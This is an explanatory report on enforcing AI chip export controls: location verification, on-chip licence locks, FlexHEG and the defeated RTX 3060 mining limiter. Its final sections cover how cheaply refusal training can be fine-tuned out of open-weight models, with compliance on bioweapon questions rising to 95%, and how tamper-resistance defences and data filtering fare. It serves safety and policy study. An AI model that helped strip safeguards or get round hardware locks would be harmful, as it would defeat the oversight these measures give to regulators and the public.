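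IAPS originally thought a worldwide system could show that chips were outside restricted countries with several dozen landmarks, most of them near those countries' borders, for less than $1 million over several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives a larger IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 each per year. The total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year is still tiny compared with the revenue from the chips.

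Developers have also tried the method on NVIDIA's H100, a chip from the generation before Blackwell. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the prototype as rudimentary but successful. According to Transformer, it used servers on Google's cloud, which suggests that an operator could rent landmarks instead of building them. Neither source reports the prototype's accuracy or any attempt to fool it.

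### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA presents Fleet Intelligence mainly as a tool for running data centres. Customers install a program that sends readings on power, temperature, errors and how busy each chip is to NVIDIA's cloud service. The service also checks the chips' firmware daily or on demand, through the attestation process described earlier. The tool is free, and NVIDIA has published the program's source code so that customers can see what it collects.

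When Reuters reported on the location technology in December 2025, NVIDIA said it had no feature to control registered systems remotely and "there is no kill switch", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025).

How the tool establishes location is less clear. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, drawing on the Reuters report, describes software that measures the delay in communication with NVIDIA's servers. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) also mentions delay. NVIDIA's technical description of the tool explains the firmware check in detail but does not mention timing. The tool does let customers group their machines by where they enrolled them.

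This gap matters because the method's security depends on who times the signed reply. The distance bound applies if NVIDIA's servers do the timing. But if a program on the customer's server times the reply and reports the result, the customer could alter the number, much as a drone owner could supply a false position. A location that the customer enters at enrolment would be weaker still. NVIDIA may well have designed the system to avoid these problems, but its public description does not show how.

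By November 30, 2026, Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA gave no total for chips in use, so the share covered is unknown. Voltgrid News noted that NVIDIA also did not say when its requirement for foreign neoclouds would start, which chips it would cover or what would happen to a provider that refused.

Fleet Intelligence can monitor NVIDIA's older Hopper chips, which include the H100, but cannot attest them. The H100 prototype suggests the hardware can support some form of signed location check, and in December 2025 NVIDIA was considering options for its older generations.

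Some sellers may adopt the tool for commercial reasons. Richard Rudometkin, a vice-president at the server company International Computer Concepts, said his firm would gladly promise to use it if this helped customers get approval for GPUs (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). He also worried that new American rules would slow business with honest buyers in Malaysia.

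Knowing a chip's correct location does not show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia without moving any hardware, and checks from every landmark would correctly place the chips in Malaysia. American rules issued in November 2026 address such rentals separately.

### When the rules are out of date

An accurate position check can still give the wrong answer if the map is out of date. On January 9, 2025, a small DJI drone hit a Canadian water-dropping aircraft fighting the Palisades Fire near Los Angeles. The FAA had temporarily restricted flights because of the fires. According to federal prosecutors, the pilot launched the drone from a parking structure in Santa Monica, flew it more than 2.5 km towards the fire and lost sight of it. The collision made a hole in the aircraft's wing, but the crew landed safely.

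DJI announced the end of its American no-fly zones on January 13, four days after the collision, so the older geofence was still in use and the change cannot have caused the accident. The pilot's lawyers said he had relied on the geofence and that it had failed.

Their statement did not explain how it failed, but a wildfire is hard to geofence. An airport stays in the same place for decades, so its zone can be stored in a drone's memory from the day of purchase. A fire zone may be only hours old. The FAA has to issue the restriction, DJI has to add it to its map, and the pilot's app has to download it before the flight. If any step is late, the drone can fly into the zone even when its location reading is accurate, because the restriction isn't on its map.

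Delay-based verification of chips largely avoids this problem because the inspector keeps the list of permitted countries. In November 2026 the US government began requiring licences for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. An inspector could apply such a change at the next measurement without updating any chips.

Location checks also depend on other information that can go out of date. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a central register of chips and their owners, which would let inspectors compare each chip's measured location with the expected one. If a company lawfully moves its servers and nobody updates the register, the chips in them will look diverted. Landmarks that use normal internet speeds also need regular recalibration, because a routing change can make a stationary chip appear to move. The design in the later document would flag a chip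 only after suspicious readings over hours or days.

If a future chip enforced the location rule itself, its problem would be closer to the drone's. It would need current rules or a recent approval from outside, and IAPS notes that it might also need a reliable clock to measure the time since it last proved its location.

### Chips that are offline or stop answering

Avellar and Grunewald point out that delay-based verification cannot detect a diversion during shipping or storage, because it starts only when someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network. If a smuggler takes the chip straight to a data centre that never connects it to a landmark, the inspector may see only a missing report rather than a false location.

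A chip that stops responding is suspicious, but the cause is often innocent. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, whose operators replaced about 0.45% of them each year. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 chips would lose about 450 a year to faults, before counting network failures, resales and machines that owners switch off to save money. Under the later design document, owners would have to report events such as resale and decommissioning. An inspector could then concentrate on chips that stopped responding without a report, though a smuggler could file a false report.

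Some data centres are cut off from the internet for security, and the Center for AI Safety suggests periodic on-site audits for them. These audits don't depend on a network connection, but they are expensive, and inspectors can be deceived. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. The alleged scheme included setting out dummy servers with copied serial-number labels for inspectors to find. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works, and note that inspectors could request a cryptographic proof of identity from a powered-on chip, which a copied label cannot provide.

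They also describe a cheaper test. An official picks a chip at random from the register and asks the owner to send it to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. The deadline limits how far away the chip can have been, as signal delay does in the landmark test. This limit is loose because an aircraft can cross most of Asia in a day, so the proposal would also require the owner to use an established shipping company, which makes it harder to send the chip from a forbidden country. The owner loses the use of the chip for a while, although the government could lend a replacement.

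All these responses need people, and Avellar and Grunewald say the Bureau of Industry and Security, which would have to do much of the work, has a small budget and outdated technology. They therefore want exporters and accredited private auditors to carry out many of the checks, although no system for accrediting such auditors exists yet.

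## Locks built into AI chips

An inspector who finds a chip in the wrong country has to get someone else to act, and the chip keeps running in the meantime. A lock inside the chip, such as one that requires an operating licence, would remove this delay. Chipmakers already make most of the parts for such a lock because data centres need them for other purposes, such as keeping out malicious firmware. It is much less clear whether these parts could stop the chip's owner from bypassing the lock.

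### From a fused key to an expired licence

At the factory, the manufacturer first writes cryptographic keys into the chip by blowing microscopic fuses, which software cannot restore. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes this arrangement on NVIDIA's H100, drawing on a 2024 working paper by Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation.

Secure boot checks the firmware's signature at start-up. On its own, it would accept old, flawed firmware, as DJI's drones did in 2017, so the chip also needs rollback protection. The chip stores the minimum version number it will accept in a counter that can only increase, and the manufacturer raises that number after fixing a flaw.

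An outsider cannot see any of this, so the chip reports its firmware state through attestation. For a lock, the report should include the minimum firmware version the chip will accept as well as the current version. Otherwise an owner could install the new firmware, pass the test and go back to the old firmware the next day.

The last link is the operating licence. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes how one might work. The licence is a small file that identifies one chip, has its own serial number, and permits a certain number of clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock). The paper's example permits 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second would use up in about a week.

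To get a licence, the owner sends the regulator the chip's identity number, by email if need be. The chip doesn't have to be online, hence the name "offline licensing". If the regulator decides that this owner may use this chip, it signs the file with its secret key and sends it back. The owner loads the file, and the chip confirms that:

- the licence names this chip;
- the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has used before;
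- the allowance is a sensible number;
- the signature matches the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.

The chip then permanently records the serial number and adds the allowance to a meter, which counts down as the chip works. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops and checks for another licence. If there isn't one, it sends an error message requesting one and does no further computing.

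The record of used licences has to be in memory that the owner cannot rewrite, and a chip may have little of this memory. Petrie thinks there may be only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence uses up one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits and a five-year working life needs licences that last at least 18 days on average. In practice they would have to last longer, because switching the chip off wipes any unused allowance and the owner then needs a new licence. Long licences are convenient for honest owners, but they also give a thief more time to use a stolen chip.

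Petrie proposes an alternative for chips without enough secure memory. The chip generates a random number each time it starts up, and the regulator signs an authorization that is valid only for that number. Old authorizations don't work after a restart, so the chip doesn't need to store a record of used ones, but the owner has to request a new one each time.

A chip with this kind of lock only checks a signature and keeps a count. The regulator decides whether to approve the chip's use, based on whatever evidence it likes, such as a delay-based location check. It can approve a legitimate owner without changing anything on the chip. DJI's drones, by contrast, had to determine on board whether a flight was allowed, and they often got this wrong for pilots who had permission.

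### What the main proposals would enforce

CNAS would put the lock in a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware was valid and up to date. The chip would also need a current licence where the rules required one. The firmware requirement may matter as much as the licence, because owners could not simply decline a security patch. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) adds that licences could also force owners to keep updating.

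CNAS wants to introduce the lock in stages. Chips exported to places with a high risk of diversion would get an early version through a firmware update, and later generations of chips would have stronger protection against physical tampering.

One of the two mechanisms in RAND's working paper is a version of offline licensing. It has the same basic parts as Petrie's, but a chip whose licence had expired would fall to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping. Intel On Demand, a scheme in which customers buy licences to unlock features of processors they already have, shows that a chipmaker can sell hardware on these terms. It is weaker evidence about security, because an Intel customer who cheats saves only the price of a feature, while a smuggler gains the use of a chip that no one may legally sell them.

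The other RAND mechanism, Fixed Set, would let each chip run at full speed but exchange data quickly with only certain other chips. Developers train the largest models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another. A buyer could therefore use a small group of chips for ordinary work, but could not combine many groups to train a leading model.

Developers are learning to train models over slow connections, which is a problem for Fixed Set but not for licensing. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents at ordinary internet speeds. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner might need to compromise only a few chips to link the separate groups, whereas a licence has to be defeated on every chip. Chips in large clusters also break down regularly, so the set has to allow some replacements.

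Petrie's design requires the least from the manufacturer because it is only a firmware update. It needs secure boot, rollback protection and some secure memory, all of which the H100 appears to have, according to NVIDIA's product documentation. The update could in principle work on chips that NVIDIA has already sold, but only if their owners install it. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty, or of favourable treatment for future purchases. That could well persuade a cloud company that buys new chips every year, but it would do little to persuade a smuggler who already has the chips and doesn't expect a warranty.

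The most ambitious proposal is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. The original *flex HEGs memo* (2024) says there must be no technically viable way to bypass the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the device. The people in charge must also be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design with a second processor, the guarantee processor, between the AI chip and the outside world. Both would be inside a tamper-proof enclosure. Since the guarantee processor could see the data and instructions going in and out, it could enforce much more specific rules than a licence can. It could cap the computation used to train a model, or halt a training run if the model scored too high on a test of dangerous capabilities. It could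 also keep a model's weights encrypted so that the model would run only on approved devices with safeguards in place. Encryption would not help with an open-weight model, which anyone can run on other hardware. The guarantee processor might have to block the chip unless it had installed new firmware in the past three months or so.

The same authors are confident that some variant of FlexHEG is feasible, but warn that early versions may have to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be. Versions with those compromises would fall some way short of the memo's first requirement.

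A single security module or guarantee processor also gives an attacker a single target. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of tiny locks across the chip instead. Each would control a small but essential operation, such as sending data left or right, and would perform it only with a valid licence of its own. An attacker would have to defeat most of the locks without damaging the circuits around them. At about 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 locks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 is enough once designers add defences against physical attack, which also take up space.

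### How long the locks would take

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates how long it would take to build FlexHEG into new chips and replace the old ones with them. The table compares these figures with the estimates for simpler locks.

| Proposal | What current chips have | What is missing | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licence (Petrie) | Secure boot, rollback protection, some secure memory | Firmware that checks licences | 3 months for a proof of concept, 6 for a more robust version; deployment within 12 at best |
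| Security module (CNAS) | Some of the components | Mainly protection against physical tampering | 18 months to 4 years of development |
| FlexHEG built into the chip (Petrie and Aarne) | Some encryption and attestation hardware | Guarantee processor and enclosure | 1 to 4 years to reach new designs; 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips |

Developing the lock often takes less time than waiting for chips without it to become obsolete. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne used figures from the research group Epoch AI to estimate that a new generation of chips takes 2.7 to 3.9 years to make the previous one useless for leading AI development. Even if a manufacturer had started work on the lock that month, their estimates imply that chips without it would remain useful for such development until sometime between about the end of 2028 and early 2033. They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027.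 Because of this delay, they also consider adding the guarantee processor to existing machines, perhaps by replacing the network card, though an attacker would probably find it easier to separate an added part from the chip than a built-in one.

Other researchers are more sceptical of the approach. Ansari quotes one group that calls remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative", and another that rates on-chip mechanisms low on technological readiness because nobody has a working prototype. Petrie's estimate of three months seems hard to reconcile with this, but much of the disagreement seems to be about whom the lock has to stop. A team could write licence-checking firmware fairly quickly if it only had to stop a company that wants to avoid trouble. Ansari considers licensing a near-term prospect with today's commercial technology, but a research problem if the lock has to withstand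 a state with the chip in its laboratory.

### What a chip closes that a 2017 drone left open

Old firmware was one of DJI's hardest problems in 2017, and rollback protection is a good answer to it. The protection only works if the manufacturer issues an update that raises the minimum version and the owner installs it. Petrie warns that a chip last updated before a flawed release could run that release indefinitely. Licensing helps because the regulator can demand proof of the update before renewing a licence. DJI had no similar way to make a pilot update a drone that was kept offline.

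Licence expiry is the other big improvement over drone safeguards. A modified drone could keep flying for years without contacting anyone, whereas a licensed chip needs a new licence each time the old one expires. However, expiry has no effect if the owner has managed to remove the licence check itself.

Some of the drone's other weaknesses have close counterparts on a chip. CopterSafe's circuit boards gave the drone a false position, and a chip owner might similarly try to make the meter undercount. Petrie suggests comparing several meters and cancelling the remaining allowance if their readings differ, but concedes that meter tampering is difficult to prevent in general. The H100 already has counters that track its operations and data transfers. According to Ansari, NVIDIA designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them, so they would be the cheapest basis for a meter but also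 the weakest against an adversary. DJI's customers could similarly reach features on its drones that its engineers needed.

A licence system also creates dangers that DJI never faced. Anyone who stole the regulator's secret key could issue unlimited valid licences, and destroying every copy of the key could shut down every chip that depended on it. To guard against theft, Petrie proposes requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. Backups kept in different places would guard against destruction. Licences would also need to last at least a few days so that a network failure did not stop a data centre.

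The owner still has the device, as in 2017. O'Gara and colleagues note that chip security has mostly aimed to protect users' secrets from attackers, but here the user may be the attacker. Ansari quotes RAND's judgement that the H100's existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Owners of AI chips can still experiment in private, as drone owners did, though each ruined chip costs far more than a ruined drone. Training a large model also takes thousands of working chips, whereas a drone pilot needed to modify only one aircraft.

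### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

NVIDIA's 2021 limit on its own GPUs is a closer precedent than the drone. People were buying up graphics cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that at the time paid people for running a particular calculation vast numbers of times. In response, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced on February 18 that the RTX 3060, a video game card due out a week later, would mine Ethereum at half speed. NVIDIA wanted to get cards to gamers, but it also had a commercial reason for the limit, because it launched a separate product for professional miners.

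According to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*, NVIDIA said that a secure handshake between the chip, its firmware and the driver (the software through which a computer controls the card) would keep users from removing the limit on Ethereum mining. NVIDIA also said that going back to an older driver would not get around the limit.

Less than three weeks after the RTX 3060 went on sale, NVIDIA released a driver that broke the card's mining limit. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reported that the driver, which was for developers and Windows testers, lacked part of the limiting code. NVIDIA said it had inadvertently included code for internal development, much as DJI reportedly had. The cards accepted the driver because it had a genuine NVIDIA signature. NVIDIA withdrew the file, but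 other people had copies, and the driver had no expiry date.

The faulty driver did less damage than it could have because it was for Windows, and large mining businesses mostly used Linux. Some of the limiter's other checks for signs of mining also still worked.

NVIDIA could fix the mining limit only on cards it had not yet shipped. In April 2021, *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reported that RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May would require a newer driver. Smith guessed that NVIDIA had blown a fuse or two in the new cards so that they would reject older firmware, which is a form of rollback protection. NVIDIA then extended the limit to newly made cards of the more powerful RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 models, according to Windows Central's *NVIDIA halves hash rate of RTX 3080, 3070, 3060 Ti*.

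The repaired limit lasted longer, but miners gradually got around it with software. By August 2021, NiceHash's mining software could reach 70% of a card's full speed, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. Another program used the idle 30% to mine a second currency at the same time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*. On May 7, 2022, NiceHash announced that its software could restore full speed on all but two of the limited models, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reports that NiceHash later reached 90% of full speed on those two models, which had a third version of the limiter.

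The limit lasted less than a month before the first serious breach, and a little over 14 months before it was almost completely defeated. It still had some effect in between, since for about nine months the best-known tools could recover only around 70% of the mining speed. Ethereum abandoned mining in September 2022, four months after the full unlock.

An operating licence would avoid one of the limiter's difficulties, which was distinguishing mining from gaming. Miners could keep adjusting their software until the limiter misclassified it. A chip would stop all computing when its licence expired, so disguising the work would gain the owner nothing. Petrie gave this as a reason licence-checking firmware would probably be simpler to build than the mining limiter. Some FlexHEG rules look more vulnerable to disguised work because they depend on recognizing a particular kind of training. O'Gara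 and colleagues expect some owners to alter their workloads to avoid recognition.

NVIDIA's accidental release is harder to dismiss, because the engineers who write licence-checking firmware will also need versions without the check for testing. If they published one by mistake, every chip that accepted it would be unlocked, and the owners would have no reason to install the fix. CNAS's separate module could limit the damage, because it would keep requiring up-to-date firmware whatever the faulty release allowed. This would work only if the module did not depend on the firmware it checks and its own firmware did not contain a similar mistake.

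### When the owner attacks the hardware

A single mining program can unlock any number of cards, but attacking the hardware itself usually takes work on each chip. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that secure boot does not completely resist physical attack, and that attackers can get unapproved firmware past the signature check on some devices. Researchers have also shown that someone with physical access can defeat attestation on commercial hardware, making a compromised machine appear secure.

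These attacks threaten different parts of the chain. An owner who extracts the chip's secret key can fake its attestation. But the chip checks licences with the regulator's public key, which cannot be used to forge them, so an owner who wanted to get around a licence would have to alter the circuit or interfere with the check.

Ansari argues that a lock need not be perfect and should be judged separately against each type of attacker. Against a company trying to dodge the rules, a lock mainly has to withstand firmware attacks, and existing features can largely stop these if manufacturers use them properly. A well-funded criminal group could physically attack selected chips. A state could take chips apart and alter their circuits, but doing this one by one to thousands of chips is unlikely to be worth the expense. Ansari thinks the greater danger from states is a hidden flaw inserted during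 design or manufacture, because it would affect a whole production run.

Petrie's embedded off-switches are meant mainly to stop a secret project with about $1 billion from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. For 10,000 chips, that budget allows about $100,000 per chip, well above the usual price of an H100. At that level of spending, the project would weigh unlocking chips against every other way of getting computing power, including renting it.

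The defenders' main reply is a tamper-evident enclosure, which cannot stop an attack but leaves lasting signs of one. Petrie and Aarne consider this enough for verifying what owners have done with their chips, since nobody could tamper with a large number of them unnoticed. Because someone has to check for these signs, Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, combine the enclosures with a register of chips and oversight of the factories, and expect intelligence agencies to search for violations. This could work between governments that have agreed to inspections, but it is much less use against smugglers, who won't agree to them.

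Petrie and colleagues propose an enclosure for chips that inspectors may never see. If someone tampered with the enclosure, it would wipe the chip's secret keys and could also blow enough fuses to destroy the chip. The circuit that does this would be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

Such an enclosure would sometimes destroy a chip by mistake. If false alarms destroyed one chip in a thousand each year, a fleet of 100,000 would lose 100 chips, on top of roughly 450 that would fail anyway at the rate in the American supercomputer study. That might be tolerable, but nobody knows whether a real enclosure could keep false alarms that rare. O'Gara and colleagues add that an enclosure could make repairs and cooling harder. Petrie and Aarne guess that operators would normally accept a 1–2% increase in cost, or about 5% if regulations required it.

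Key revocation limits how far a successful attack can spread. A manufacturer can revoke a compromised firmware-signing key, a feature listed in the H100's documentation, and an inspector can stop trusting the attestation key of a chip known to be compromised. If every chip has its own secret key, stealing one does not expose the others. But revocation cannot switch off a chip whose owner has already removed the licence check, because that chip no longer needs anything from the regulator to run. It will keep working until somebody finds it.

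## Refusal training when the user holds the weights

A chip's owner has to get past a signature check or alter a circuit to unlock it. An open-weight model has no equivalent of either. The developer can sign the file so that users can recognize the original, but the program that loads the file belongs to the user and will also run an altered copy. Some developers also publish filters that screen requests and answers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such filters trivial to disable, since they are separate from the model. The remaining safeguard is the refusal behavior trained into the weights.

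### What refusal training changes

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one of the more likely ones. Before refusal training, the most likely answer to a question about how to make a toxin may begin with an explanation. Refusal training makes an apology the most likely opening instead. The explanation becomes improbable, but most of what the model learned about toxins from its training text is still in the weights.

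Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, checked this by removing the refusals from a range of models and testing their knowledge before and after. They used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that are mostly harmless but serve as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They read off the probability of each choice, so they got an answer even from a model that would have refused. Removing the refusals hardly changed accuracy.

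### The cost of undoing it

Developers usually teach a model to refuse certain requests by fine-tuning it, which means training the existing model further on a much smaller set of examples. A user who holds the weights can fine-tune the model to stop refusing, with far less computing power than the developer used to build it.

A common rule of thumb says that training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and *D* is the number of tokens of training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. For a model with 70 billion parameters:

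- the original training on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations;
- retraining on 10 million tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^6) = 4.2 × 10^18 operations.

The original training takes 1.5 million times as much computation as the retraining. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) prices an hour on an H100 chip at $4. Under its efficiency assumptions, the original training would cost about $21 million and the retraining about $14. The actual cost of retraining would be somewhat higher, because a model of this size needs several chips at once and the owner may need several attempts. But the developer has already paid for the expensive part, the model's knowledge of language, science and programming.

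This also limits what chip safeguards could do. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests logging training runs through attestation and capping the computation available to unattested jobs. Such a cap might catch the original training, but the retraining in this example amounts to about three and a half hours on one H100. A cap low enough to prevent that would also prevent much ordinary work.

### Models with the refusals removed

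Dombrowski and colleagues, of the research organisation FAR.AI, studied Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. To measure compliance, they compiled 1,111 questions about biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the questions on biological weapons when their safeguards were intact, and with up to 95% when the safeguards were removed. Fine-tuning on 51 examples was enough to produce a large increase in compliance.

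The researchers estimated a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" by multiplying its compliance rate by its WMDP accuracy. The safety gap is how much this figure rises when someone removes the safeguards. On the biology questions, accuracy rose from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to about 85% for the largest. If both complied 95% of the time without safeguards, they would score 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.52 and 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.81. If both complied 5% of the time with safeguards, they would score 0.03 and 0.04, so a developer who tested only the safeguarded versions would see almost no difference between them. Larger models answer more of the questions correctly, so the gap grows with size even if their safeguards are no easier to remove.

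The score is rough. Each WMDP question has four choices, so a model that knew nothing but always complied would still get about 0.25. Answering a multiple-choice question is also much easier than guiding someone through laboratory work. One of the two removal methods lowered the quality of the models' answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though less in larger models. The other method had no noticeable effect on quality.

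*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison, covering 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters and nine kinds of tampering. Two of the nine were fine-tuning on harmless data, to see whether refusals would erode by accident. For each pairing of model and method, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings. The researchers kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth.

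That condition matters because crude tampering can ruin a model. Without the condition, the score of one model with 8 billion parameters fell from 59% to 18% on the knowledge test. A model that damaged may comply with every request but be of little use to a criminal.

The harmfulness score ran from 0 to 1 and reflected how compliant, specific and convincing the answers were. All 21 models scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no special defences reached 0.86 to 0.90. In a preliminary test of larger models, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version under the same kind of tampering. One Mistral model already scored 0.64 before anyone tampered with it.

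The models in both studies are older and weaker than the best open-weight models of late 2026. If the trend that Dombrowski and colleagues found has continued, removing a current model's refusals would expose considerably more than it did in those studies.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Some researchers have tried to build refusals that survive fine-tuning. In a method called TAR, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack on the model during training and adjusts the weights so that the next simulated attack achieves less. Another approach, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful requests so that the model cannot produce a coherent answer even if it starts one.

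Five of the 21 models that Hossain and colleagues tested were versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with defences of this kind. TAR reduced the worst-case harmfulness score the most, by 0.12, but even before any tampering, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, though some came from failing to follow the required answer format. CRL, an extension of circuit breaking, kept the model's abilities but lowered the worst-case score only from 0.88 to 0.87. It did more against accidental erosion, cutting the average harmfulness score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26.

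The team itself then applied seven defences to three models. TAR again helped slightly on one model and not at all on the other two. Two other defences badly damaged the Llama models' abilities, and the models still gave harmful answers after tampering.

The results looked better when the researchers weakened the attack to at most 64 training steps (updates of the weights), with only 2% of the data harmful. Under these conditions, a defence called Booster cut one Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength version of the same attack, neither of the two defences tested this way kept the score below 0.82. A defence like Booster could therefore help a company whose training data accidentally contains a little harmful material, but it would not stop someone who wanted to remove the refusals.

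This may explain why published claims about such defences have held up badly. An earlier review, which Hossain and colleagues cite, found that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while independent testers defeat them in several hundred. Researchers who choose both the defence and the attacks used to test it can easily miss an attack that works.

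Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make them harder to remove. The owner could always overwrite every weight and retrain the model from scratch, so defeating a defence need never cost more than building a new model. In the earlier example, that leaves a very wide range between $14 and $21 million, and defences applied after the main training have stayed near the bottom of it.

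### Leaving the knowledge out

DJI's 500-metre height cap was a software setting. The motors and battery could take the aircraft higher, so an owner who changed the setting could immediately fly as high as the hardware allowed. Refusal training resembles that cap because it suppresses an ability the model still has. A model that never learned the dangerous material is more like an aircraft whose motors are too weak to reach 500 metres. The owner would have to fit better motors to go higher. For a model, that means finding suitable training data and teaching it the missing subject.

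O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to build such a model by filtering its pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their filter searched each document for terms typical of research relevant to biological weapons. The strictest version removed any document with two or more such terms, about 8% of the total. In a less strict version, a small AI classifier rechecked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

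The researchers also had to fix the WMDP test, because always choosing the longest answer got 46% of the biology questions right. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model could not compare the choices, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

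To test tamper resistance, the team fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of papers related to biological threats, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with the best defences added after training. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not give the filtered models knowledge of biological threats.

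This is still a small amount of retraining in absolute terms. The 305 million tokens are about 1/1,800 of the original training text. The team's retraining runs took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a single run would cost about $50 for an attacker who already had suitable data and the skill to use it.

O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle may be data. The WMDP questions and accompanying papers cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they are a fairly harmless substitute for the material needed to teach a model to help with a real weapon. Experts would have to assemble that material, which is much more sensitive, and nobody has measured how good it would have to be.

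Maiwald and colleagues tested data filtering in a case where the removed data is easy to get. They trained protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of text, on data that excluded viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but left them about as good with other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored almost all of the lost ability. For the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters, full recovery cost at most $79 of computing, three to six times as much as for a model with 650 million parameters.

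An attacker can also bypass the filter without retraining the model. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. This is like carrying a weak drone to the top of a tower and launching it from there. Circuit breaking blocked the use of supplied passages, so the researchers recommend combining it with filtering. However, no combination withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages. They add that the model may not help such an attacker much, because a person who can find the right passage can also read it.

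Filtering also seems to work only for certain kinds of harm. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, so removing them leaves a substantial gap in what the model knows. But a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or to attempt whatever the user asks, and models trained on data filtered for toxic text have sometimes been easier to manipulate than those trained on unfiltered data. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security, which draw on much of the same knowledge.

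The newest approach combines filtering with training that makes the model worse at the dangerous subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested this on models of up to about 1 billion parameters, with medicine standing in for a dangerous subject. They filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, once every 50 training steps, they used some of the removed text to make the model worse at predicting medical writing.

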